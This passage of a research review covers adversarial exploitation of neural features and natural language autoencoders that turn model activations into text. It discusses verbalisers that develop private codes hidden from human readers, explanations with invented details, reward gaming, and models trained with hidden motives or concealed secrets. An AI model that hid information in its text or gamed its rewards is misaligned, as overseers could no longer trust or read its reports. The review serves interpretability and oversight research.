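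Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in a small network where they could calculate the correct class for any input. Each input contained numbers that counted as evidence for different classes, and the correct class was the one with the most evidence. The network had to compress the input into fewer numbers than there were classes before classifying it. An exploit was a small change to the input that altered the network's classification but not the correct class.

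The most effective change provably alters each piece of evidence in proportion to how far its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions. The toy model follows the same rule, with each strength proportional to its weight. A gradient search found changes close to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no exploit.

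Stevinson and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, though it was weaker in realistic ones. An attack that made a truck look like a car to the network also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the network compressed ten classes into two numbers, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well (correlation 0.89), but with ten numbers the correlation was only 0.16. The two-number network was also too inaccurate to be useful, classifying just 59% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-number network. However, a common training penalty on large weights also strengthened the effect without any forced compression.

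They claim that interference is enough to cause exploits, but not that it causes most of them. They didn't attack a language model, but they point out that Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers, so the directions for those tokens must overlap. They also expect inputs that exploit interference to lie outside natural data, which doesn't combine features in the required way. If so, even a perfect search might produce text that isn't natural language, because such text can exploit interference.

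Tokens that the model hardly saw in training are another possible source of exploitable responses. Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to repeat tokens and found 141 that caused strange behaviour. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". They tentatively suggest that the vocabulary came from raw web data, including game logs and the back ends of online shops, while the training text was more carefully selected. Training would then have done little to shape how the model represents these tokens, so their effect on any given neuron could be almost arbitrary.

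One token on their list, "ItemTracker", was also the strongest single token for one of the four GPT-2 neurons in *Language Model Features*. If each neuron's strongest token were drawn at random from the vocabulary, at least one of the four would be on the list only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence that searches favour such tokens, because it comes from one neuron in an old model.

Inputs that share the theme can also exploit a target by setting off several of its triggers at once, as some strings for the "example" neuron do. One of these, "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if", has a cross-entropy of 3.81, which is about average for real text, so a fluency penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent inputs from combining triggers.

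*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides more direct evidence that SAE latents are exploitable. The researchers adapted GCG to change which latents a text activates. In the example they show, replacing one token doubled the overlap between two texts' active latents. This example was picked to illustrate a successful attack, so it shows that a single token can be enough, but not how often this happens.

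A high activation gives some protection against these problems. Cardoso and colleagues expect latents to interfere with each other mainly at lower activations, which fits their finding that raters understood strings with higher activations better. If unrelated inputs can raise an activation only to a certain level, any string that exceeds that level must contain some of the theme. But stacked triggers produce some of the highest activations, so a high activation is better evidence that part of the string fits the theme than that all of it does.

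### Different pictures, nearly the same activation

Most of the evidence on exploitability comes from image models. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, changed a photograph so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, but its activations came to resemble those of another photograph. For a source image $x$, a target image $x_t$ and the activations $f_l$ of layer $l$, their search looks for

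$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x_t) \rVert^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every pixel } j$$

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an experiment that used an inversion method to turn an altered image's activations back into a picture. The result looked like the target. If the source were a dog and the target a ship, the inversion would show a ship, although the network had received a picture of a dog. So even a readable inversion may look nothing like the input that produced the activation.

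In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that such pairs are easy to produce. They started from a random photograph and adjusted it until its activations in the second-to-last layer nearly matched those of a second photograph. The result usually still looked like the first. They argue that if those activations encoded what people see in an image, images with similar activations would look similar.

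Perception researchers call inputs like these metamers. *MAME*, which presents a method for finding metamers with feedback from human viewers, defines them as stimuli that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to vision and hearing, and concluded that artificial and biological networks ignore different changes in their inputs, so two inputs can be equivalent to an artificial network but not to a person.

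These image results apply only partly to text. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, and the layer that Engstrom and colleagues matched has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, so many different images can share an activation. Text changes only in whole tokens, and almost surely no two texts share a whole activation exactly. The image results are therefore a better guide to searches that accept a loose match or maximise a single feature than to searches for an exact match. The closest parallel is probably the unrelated passages that text encoders scored as similar.

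### Training the exploits away

Adversarial training makes a network less exploitable. Instead of minimising the average error $L$ on the training examples, it minimises the error after the worst small change $\delta$ to each one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. In the toy model, this would roughly be like lowering $b$, so the best inputs should contain more of the theme.

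Engstrom and colleagues found what this predicts when they compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier. With the adversarially trained version, they altered a photograph to match the activations of a target photograph. The resulting image resembled the target whichever photograph they started from, even when the target showed a kind of object that was not in the training data.

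They also tried to match the target while staying close to the starting photograph. In the standard network, they could get very near the target's activations with little visible change. In the adversarially trained network, they could get that close only by allowing changes much larger than those used in training. The failed search doesn't rule out an unrelated match, but such matches were at least much harder to find.

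Maximising single numbers in the same layer gave similar results. In the standard network, the search easily reached high activations, but the images looked meaningless or much like the starting image. In the adversarially trained network, the search produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, without any penalty for unnatural images. Maximising the same number from different starting points, including random noise, produced the same pattern, which also appeared in the real photographs for which that number was highest.

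That agreement with real photographs is good evidence that the patterns reflect what the network normally responds to. But Engstrom and colleagues relied on their own judgement of the images rather than asking independent viewers. The readable images also come from the adversarially trained network. Training a network to ignore changes that people ignore may also change which features it learns, so the images don't necessarily show what the standard network has learned.

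No published study appears to have made this comparison in a language model that generates text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test, in *Robustness in Both Domains*, on the text encoder of CLIP, a model that gives matching captions and images similar embeddings. During training, they looked for the single-character change that moved a caption's embedding furthest, then adjusted the encoder to keep the altered caption's embedding close to the original's. This training raised one model's accuracy at classifying news texts from about 45% to 63% when one character of each text was under attack.

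Another of their tests is closer to the kind of exploitability that matters for activation targets. They changed two characters of a caption to make its embedding more like that of an unrelated sentence, such as one about a pyramid. The share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first fell from 49% to 31% for the standard model, and from 49% to 40% for the robust version.

They then tried to recover 100 captions from their embeddings, using the search from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* and starting from random tokens:

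| Model | Text encoder | Similarity to the target embedding | Words recovered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Standard | 0.89 | 34.4% | 8.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Robust | 0.95 | 46.4% | 12.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Standard | 0.86 | 33.5% | 8.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Robust | 0.93 | 49.0% | 13.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Standard | 0.94 | 43.7% | 5.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Robust | 0.96 | 54.8% | 12.2 |

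BLEU measures overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 100 and takes word order into account. The robust encoders did better on every measure, but the BLEU scores were still low, so the recovered words were mostly in the wrong order. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this happens because CLIP treats a caption rather like an unordered collection of words. If so, even a much more robust encoder might not favour sentences over jumbled keywords.

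For the caption "An old victorian style bed frame in a bedroom.", the largest robust encoder led to "a victorian style bed frame uas in a bedroom", while the standard one led to a string that begins "eighsundaymotivation throwback" and ends "victorian bed". The robust encoder's string isn't always more readable, though. For a caption about a clean kitchen with white, open windows, it was "an clean and white kitchen with windows thwindows", while the standard encoder's was "view of a white kitchen and nicely clean windows".

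These results support the prediction, but there is another possible explanation. The search also matched the robust encoders' embeddings more closely, so it may have recovered more words because it got closer to the target, not because fewer unrelated strings were available. One could test this by stopping both searches at comparable distances from the target and comparing the words they recover. Raw similarity scores may not be comparable between encoders, so each distance would need to be scaled by something like the typical distance between two captions.

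The training also protected the encoders against typos, whereas the search swaps whole tokens. An encoder that is robust to typos gives "baseball" and "basebalm" similar embeddings, so more misspelled strings should match the target well. A reader could still recognise the subject of such strings, so robustness can make the theme clearer without making the text more fluent.

### Features or bugs

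If robust training removes some of a model's responses, it matters whether those responses were mistakes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them reflect real patterns in the data that people don't notice. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it remains so after the worst allowed change:

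$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not penalise it, because it improves accuracy on ordinary images.

To test whether exploits use such features, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels. When they chose the new classes at random, it got 63% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%.

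Traces of ordinary, visible features might explain some of that result. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues therefore gave all the images in each class the label of one other class, so that all dogs might be labelled as cats. A classifier that relied on the visible features would then do badly on real images. The new classifier still got 44% of them right, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also help to identify real photographs.

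Another of their experiments is closer to a search for a target activation. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until its activations in a standard network matched those of the original. The adjusted images mostly still looked like the unrelated ones. But when they gave these images the labels of the originals and trained new classifiers on them, the classifiers did well on ordinary photographs, even when their architecture differed from that of the first network. An optimised input can therefore contain a lot of information about its target that another network can learn from but a person can't see.

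Not every exploit uses such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, had constructed adversarial examples that don't use them and can't teach a new classifier anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. This distinction suggests testing an exploit on separately trained models, which it should also affect if it relies on a shared pattern in the data, but usually shouldn't if it relies on one model's blind spot.

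Patterns that look meaningless may also have meaningful origins. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust feature. One kind responds to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but occur alongside recognisable ones. The other responds to dataset artefacts unconnected to anything recognisable.

Optimised text probably contains both features and bugs. In the garbled string for the Victorian bed, "throwback" might appear because people use the word for old photographs, and a later fragment contains "intimacy", which fits a bedroom. The words "wiki" and "edit" in strings for Wikipedia sentences are probably also learned associations. "SolidGoldMagikarp" seems more like a bug, since the model had little chance to learn any pattern that involves it. Checking whether a token occurs unusually often near the theme in a large corpus would help distinguish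 features from bugs.

A reader who doesn't know these associations may dismiss a useful clue as noise, and a fluency penalty may remove it. Ilyas and colleagues object to forcing explanations to look natural because this hides features that the model uses. Engstrom and colleagues add that, as with fluent text, the model's contribution becomes hard to separate from that of the preference for natural-looking explanations. Both groups recommend changing how the model is trained instead, which is not much help to someone who wants to understand an existing model.

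In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a measure of interpretability to two methods that search for prompts for GPT-2. They describe a fundamental trade-off between how interpretable the prompts were and how well they worked, and report odd behaviour when they optimised for the measure. Such a measure is also a score, so a search can exploit it too.

### What a feature means and what sets it off

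A string that exploits a latent still reveals a fact about the model. If a jumble of tokens activates a latent for bridges, an explanation of that latent that mentions only bridges is incomplete. However, the jumble shows what can activate the latent, not what the latent means in ordinary use.

Suppose the bridge latent is highly active in 1,000 passages of a large corpus, and 950 of them are about bridges. In ordinary use, a passage that strongly activates the latent is then about bridges 95% of the time. A garbled string that activates it even more strongly doesn't change this figure, because nobody ordinarily writes such strings. But if a company uses the latent to detect texts about bridges, someone could use the string to cause false alarms, so the company would need to know about it however rare it is in the corpus.

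*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that feature visualisation can produce pictures unrelated to how a network processes ordinary images. The researchers added a "fooling circuit" to an image classifier so that feature visualisation produced pictures of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa. The network remained as accurate as before on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. This is possible because the search used in feature visualisation passes through images unlike any photograph, and an accuracy test on photographs doesn't check how the network responds to those images.

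Someone with access to the model has to build such a circuit deliberately. It could probably work in a language model too, since simple classifiers can tell garbled prompts from natural ones by their activations, and a circuit could use the same difference. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces anything so extreme. But because such a circuit is possible, a clear theme in an optimised string is not enough to establish what a feature does on real text.

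To find out what a feature means in ordinary use, researchers can put the suspected tokens into natural sentences. If "ponte" raises a bridge latent's activation in sensible Italian sentences about bridges, it belongs to the latent's theme. If it raises the activation only between two particular fragments of code, it is probably part of an exploit. Researchers can also check real passages that activate the latent at several levels, not just the highest, to see whether weaker responses have the same theme.

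To find out how exploitable a feature is, researchers could run the search twice, once without restrictions and once with everything related to the theme banned. In the toy model, if the best score without the theme is a fraction $r$ of the best score with it, the theme's share is $1 - r^2$. With $b = 0.2$, banning the theme lowers the best score only from 2.24 to 2, so $r$ is 0.89 and the share is 20%. With $b = 0.1$, $r$ is 0.71 and the share is 50%.

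The formula wouldn't hold exactly for a real latent, but the ratio would still be informative. If banning the theme hardly lowered the score, the garbled parts of a string would probably reveal little. The ban would be hard to enforce. When Thompson and colleagues banned "dog", their search used "canine" instead, so the list of banned words would have to grow until it covered every synonym, translation and misspelling the search could use.

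## Systems trained to write text that reproduces an activation

All the searches so far run candidate strings through a fixed model, so they can exploit only the model's existing responses. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, instead trains two networks together. The verbaliser writes a text from an activation, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation, without running it through the original model. Training aims to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original. The verbaliser writes mostly readable English, but because the reconstructor is trained with it, the text could come to encode information in a way that only the reconstructor can decode.

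### Two networks and one error

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make both networks from copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation a few short paragraphs long, under 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

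With $V$ for the verbaliser, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for the explanation, both networks minimise the error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

This is the squared distance used in a search for a whole activation, except that $R(z)$ replaces $h(z)$, the activation that the original model would produce on reading $z$. $R(z)$ and $h(z)$ need not be similar.

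Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A system that always returned the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

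The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its words are discrete choices and so it can't be trained by regression. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

A plain copy of a model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so its first explanations are nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training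 then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

The other safeguard is a KL penalty. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it, the penalty compares the verbaliser's next-token probabilities with those it had just after the warm start. If $V_0$ is that earlier verbaliser and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the verbaliser's objective is roughly

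$$\max_V \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V(\cdot \mid h) \,\Vert\, V_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

For a fixed reconstructor, this has a known solution:

$$V(z \mid h) \propto V_0(z \mid h)\, e^{-\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and, after the warm start, a garbled text was a trillion times less likely than a certain sentence. The garbled text could become equally likely only if its error were 0.28 lower than the sentence's. This is impossible if the sentence's error is already 0.15, because the error cannot be negative.

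The penalty keeps the text readable, much as a fluency penalty does, but it favours what the verbaliser would have written about the same activation after the warm start rather than text that is likely in general. The English and layout of the explanations come largely from Claude's summaries, so their readability is not evidence that the activation itself favours sentences.

### How the writing changes

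In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though FVE rose. So reconstruction error alone isn't enough to keep text in natural language, even when a language model writes the text and there is no token-swap search to get stuck. But these verbalisers were already writing nonsense when training began, so the runs don't show that the garbled text reconstructed activations better than the best English explanations would have.

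With the warm start, the explanations remained readable, but their writing quality fell steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't find this surprising, because nothing in the objective rewards good writing. Part of the decline may come from using the logarithm of the error in the verbaliser's reward. In informal tests, training without the logarithm was slower but gave much better writing and coherence at the same FVE.

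The verbaliser can also drift towards copying the text that produced the activation. The reconstructor began as part of the same model, so it could reconstruct the activation by processing the copied text again. Some explanations quote whole sentences from the original. The training texts are longer than the verbaliser's 500-token limit, so it can't copy them in full, but copying only the last few hundred tokens might be enough for a good reconstruction.

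### Looking for a private code

Suppose the verbaliser wrote "cat" wherever it now writes "dog" and the other way round, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before processing the text. Every reconstruction would stay the same, although a human reader would now get the wrong animal. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves this for any reversible relabelling $\sigma$ of the texts:

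$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

Any score that depends only on the round trip, such as FVE, therefore can't measure what the words mean to an outsider. The proof shows only that FVE couldn't detect such codes, not that training leads to them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by editing finished explanations and measuring how far FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and these drops did not grow over training. Rewriting them for coherence or compressing them into two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, but both changes also remove information, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

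These tests would catch a code that depended on exact wording or on the order of the points, but they could easily miss one that used false statements. For example, if the verbaliser always wrote that a story takes place in Paris to mean that the next word is a verb, the French translation would still mention Paris, so the code would survive.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of roughly this kind in a synthetic setting. Each text filled the slots of a fixed template for a story or a marketplace, so Dingeto knew which statements were true. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. One code used a slot whose value the model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained that value.

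Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbaliser. In the slots with codes, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True statements kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. These were toy systems with templated sentences, so they had few ways to pass on information other than the choice of words for the slots.

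Denamganaï similarly swapped reconstructors between the NLAs that Anthropic's researchers released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The task was to use an explanation to pick out a true account of a conversation from altered versions. For Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did about as well as Qwen's own. For Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did clearly better than Qwen's, but only when the true account kept its original wording. When the account was paraphrased, Qwen's reconstructor did better, which Denamganaï doesn't explain. The released NLAs may therefore have some private conventions, but nothing like a complete code.

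### True themes and invented details

A readable explanation can still be false. To measure how often, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into claims and check each against the text. The text supported about 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. In one case, the NLA correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but named a source that the text never mentioned.

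The paper's example of a rhyming couplet shows the same thematic signal. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude has written the second line, the explanation repeatedly mentions a rabbit. It also contains a line about painting in a white jacket, which is nowhere in the prompt.

To test whether the rabbit mattered, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended on "mouse" or "house" about half the time or somewhat more often. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no such effect in Opus 4.6,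 though it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to be involved in planning rhymes. So the word reflects something the model uses, even though the reconstruction doesn't always work as a substitute for the activation.

Removing true claims raised the reconstruction error more than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the text raised it more than removing unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so the error is only a weak guide to whether a particular claim is true. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so repetition is another guide.

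Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstructor need not be responding to truth. A false claim about the right dynasty can move the reconstruction close to the target, while one about cooking moves it elsewhere. The order of the results fits this idea, as true claims are usually nearest to the target. They also note that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although an objective that penalised falsehood should have reduced it.

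Dingeto's audit of Qwen's NLA suggests that specific claims hardly matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, such as a different name or number, and found a clear effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of them. The 2% is a lower bound, because a check with topics known to be in the activation detected only 28% of those topics. The reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. Explanations seem to work partly as lists of keywords in grammatical sentences, a little like garbled prompts in which only some of the tokens carry the theme.

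A claim's position in the explanation also affects how much it contributes to the reconstruction. *some observations about nla explanations*, a blog post about Gemma 3 12B, reports that nearly all the explanations have three paragraphs, which identify the kind of document, quote the surrounding text and describe the final token, in that order. Removing the last paragraph increased the reconstruction error far more than removing the other two together. The post attributes this format to the instructions for the warm-start summaries, which specify that the end of the text should be described last. A reader could easily focus on the opening paragraph, which describes what the text is about but contributes much less to the reconstruction.

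Themes can still help someone who doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes a test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor had to discover the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% using other tools. This is closer to a blind test than anything researchers have done with optimised strings, although the auditor could also question the model and gather explanations from many tokens. Anthropic's researchers read explanations for their themes rather than for single claims, and try to confirm their findings in other ways.

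### Starting from false explanations

If the English comes from the warm start, the accuracy may too. Zhang and Turner tested this in 2026 by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B from different sets of summaries. For one set, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. About a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Denamganaï cites the study as evidence that good reconstruction doesn't ensure believable text.

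| Warm-start summaries | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as "plausible" here if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text. Nobody could check whether it also correctly described what the model was computing. Joint training almost closed the gap in FVE but left the explanations from the false start about a tenth as plausible as the normal explanations. It also made the normal explanations less plausible than they had been after the warm start.

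Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true words are enough to reconstruct the activation. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the correct last word of the text, and the last paragraph of the summary matters most for reconstruction. In a side experiment, they kept only the last paragraph of each normal summary, and the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 with less training.

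The second possibility is that the false claims are informative. If Claude's inventions about textile workshops differ systematically from its inventions about exercise machines, the reconstructor can learn which inventions go with which activations. That would be a code that begins in Claude's summaries and not in the joint training. Both possibilities could be true, but the side experiment supports only the first. Running the false explanations through the reconstructor without their last paragraph would show how much the rest contributes.

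More encouragingly, the study found that when every warm-start summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, joint training removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 rounds. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned it after 200 rounds. A sentence that is the same for every activation wastes some of the 150 tokens allowed for each explanation. GCG's fixed-length strings, by contrast, often keep their useless tokens.

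The study covered one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic used for the same model. Even its normal NLA wrote far fewer plausible claims than the NLA for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE (0.61). The two studies used different judges and scoring rules, so their shares of true claims aren't directly comparable, and a larger model might recover better from a false start. But the result shows that a high FVE can't be taken as a sign that most of the claims are true.

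### A similar state instead of an explanation

Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. Like theirs, it uses one network to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation, with a warm start, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. Chalnev's warm start uses questions about activations and predicting neighbouring tokens instead of summaries. In early results on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the reconstructed activations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals.

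The descriptions often kept the structure of the text but changed the details. For a problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev criticises the reward for favouring text that puts the model in a similar state, whether or not the text explains that state. The reconstructing network is a modified copy of the original model and uses the same layer, so guessing the original text is an easy way to score well. Such a guess would be useful for recovering a hidden prompt, but it adds little to an understanding of what the model computed from the prompt.

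Chalnev took activations just after arithmetic prompts such as "4 * 7 =", and the descriptions mostly gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. The descriptions left out information that was in the activations, since a simple linear classifier could recover the first digit of the answer from the same activations every time on problems of medium difficulty.

A verbaliser can also make the opposite error, because it is a capable language model. If it guesses the problem from the activation, it may solve the problem itself and write an answer that the activation did not contain. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports both difficulties in a related kind of system, which learns to answer questions about activations without reconstructing them. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation, and some answers could have come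 from the system's own knowledge.

Denamganaï measured how much this matters to a reader. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote short true accounts, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-traveling". A second language model read the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that fitted it best.

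| What the judge read | True account ranked above accounts of other conversations | True account ranked above altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| The NLA's explanation | 86% | 62% |
| The conversation itself | 97% | 99.9% |

Chance is 50%, but the judge ranked the true account above the altered versions 56% of the time even with an explanation from the wrong conversation, presumably because of how the accounts were worded. The right explanation therefore added only about 5 percentage points. It added about twice as much for Gemma-3-12B, still far less than the conversation provides. Chalnev's descriptions had the same strength, since a search among 1,000 activations matched a description to the right one 95.7% of the time.

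Some of the missing detail may never have been in the activation. A linear classifier applied directly to the activation also did poorly on the altered accounts, and a single position near the end of a conversation needn't encode every earlier fact. The high score for the conversation itself is also partly due to selection, since Denamganaï kept only rivals that another judge had rejected after reading the conversation. But the contrast between the two columns is consistent with the training objective, which rewards a text for leading back to its activation, not for ruling out false accounts of the same conversation.

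### Training for more than reconstruction

Later work has tried to make the explanations more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them on several tasks throughout training. In one task, Qwen had to infer the historical period of a book, the age of a blogger or the native language of an essay's writer. It was nearly always more accurate when it read explanations of activations from the text than when it read the text itself. So explanations can reveal information that the model can't readily report, although the verbaliser may have made some of the inferences itself.

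Performance on every task improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, it fell on historical periods and on naming the method behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may have replaced this information with content more useful for rebuilding the activation. More optimisation can therefore raise a text's reconstruction score while making the text less useful to a reader, even if it stays in English.

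They also added a reward for claims that a language model judged true and a penalty for those it judged false. Applying this only in the last 50 rounds made the checkable claims substantially more accurate but somewhat reduced sensitivity to concepts that researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied it throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false.

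Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward rose, but an independent audit found no improvement, because the verbaliser had only rearranged its sentences in a way that raised the reward. Dingeto then changed the model under study, as work on adversarially trained image classifiers would suggest. During that model's training, extra linear predictors encouraged it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations.

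In the synthetic setting, new NLAs for the changed model almost always stated those facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. In the small language model Pythia-160M, simple classifiers could read the facts reliably, but a new verbaliser stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. The method also requires choosing the facts in advance, which removes much of the appeal of a free description.

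An NLA can also describe targets that don't come from any one text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gave NLAs the difference between a model's activations and those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the altered models, and further training on such differences improved the results for models not used in that training. Because the target is a change in the model rather than the state produced by a prompt, the verbaliser has no original text to copy. The secret word is also known, so the descriptions can be checked against it without relying on the reconstruction error.
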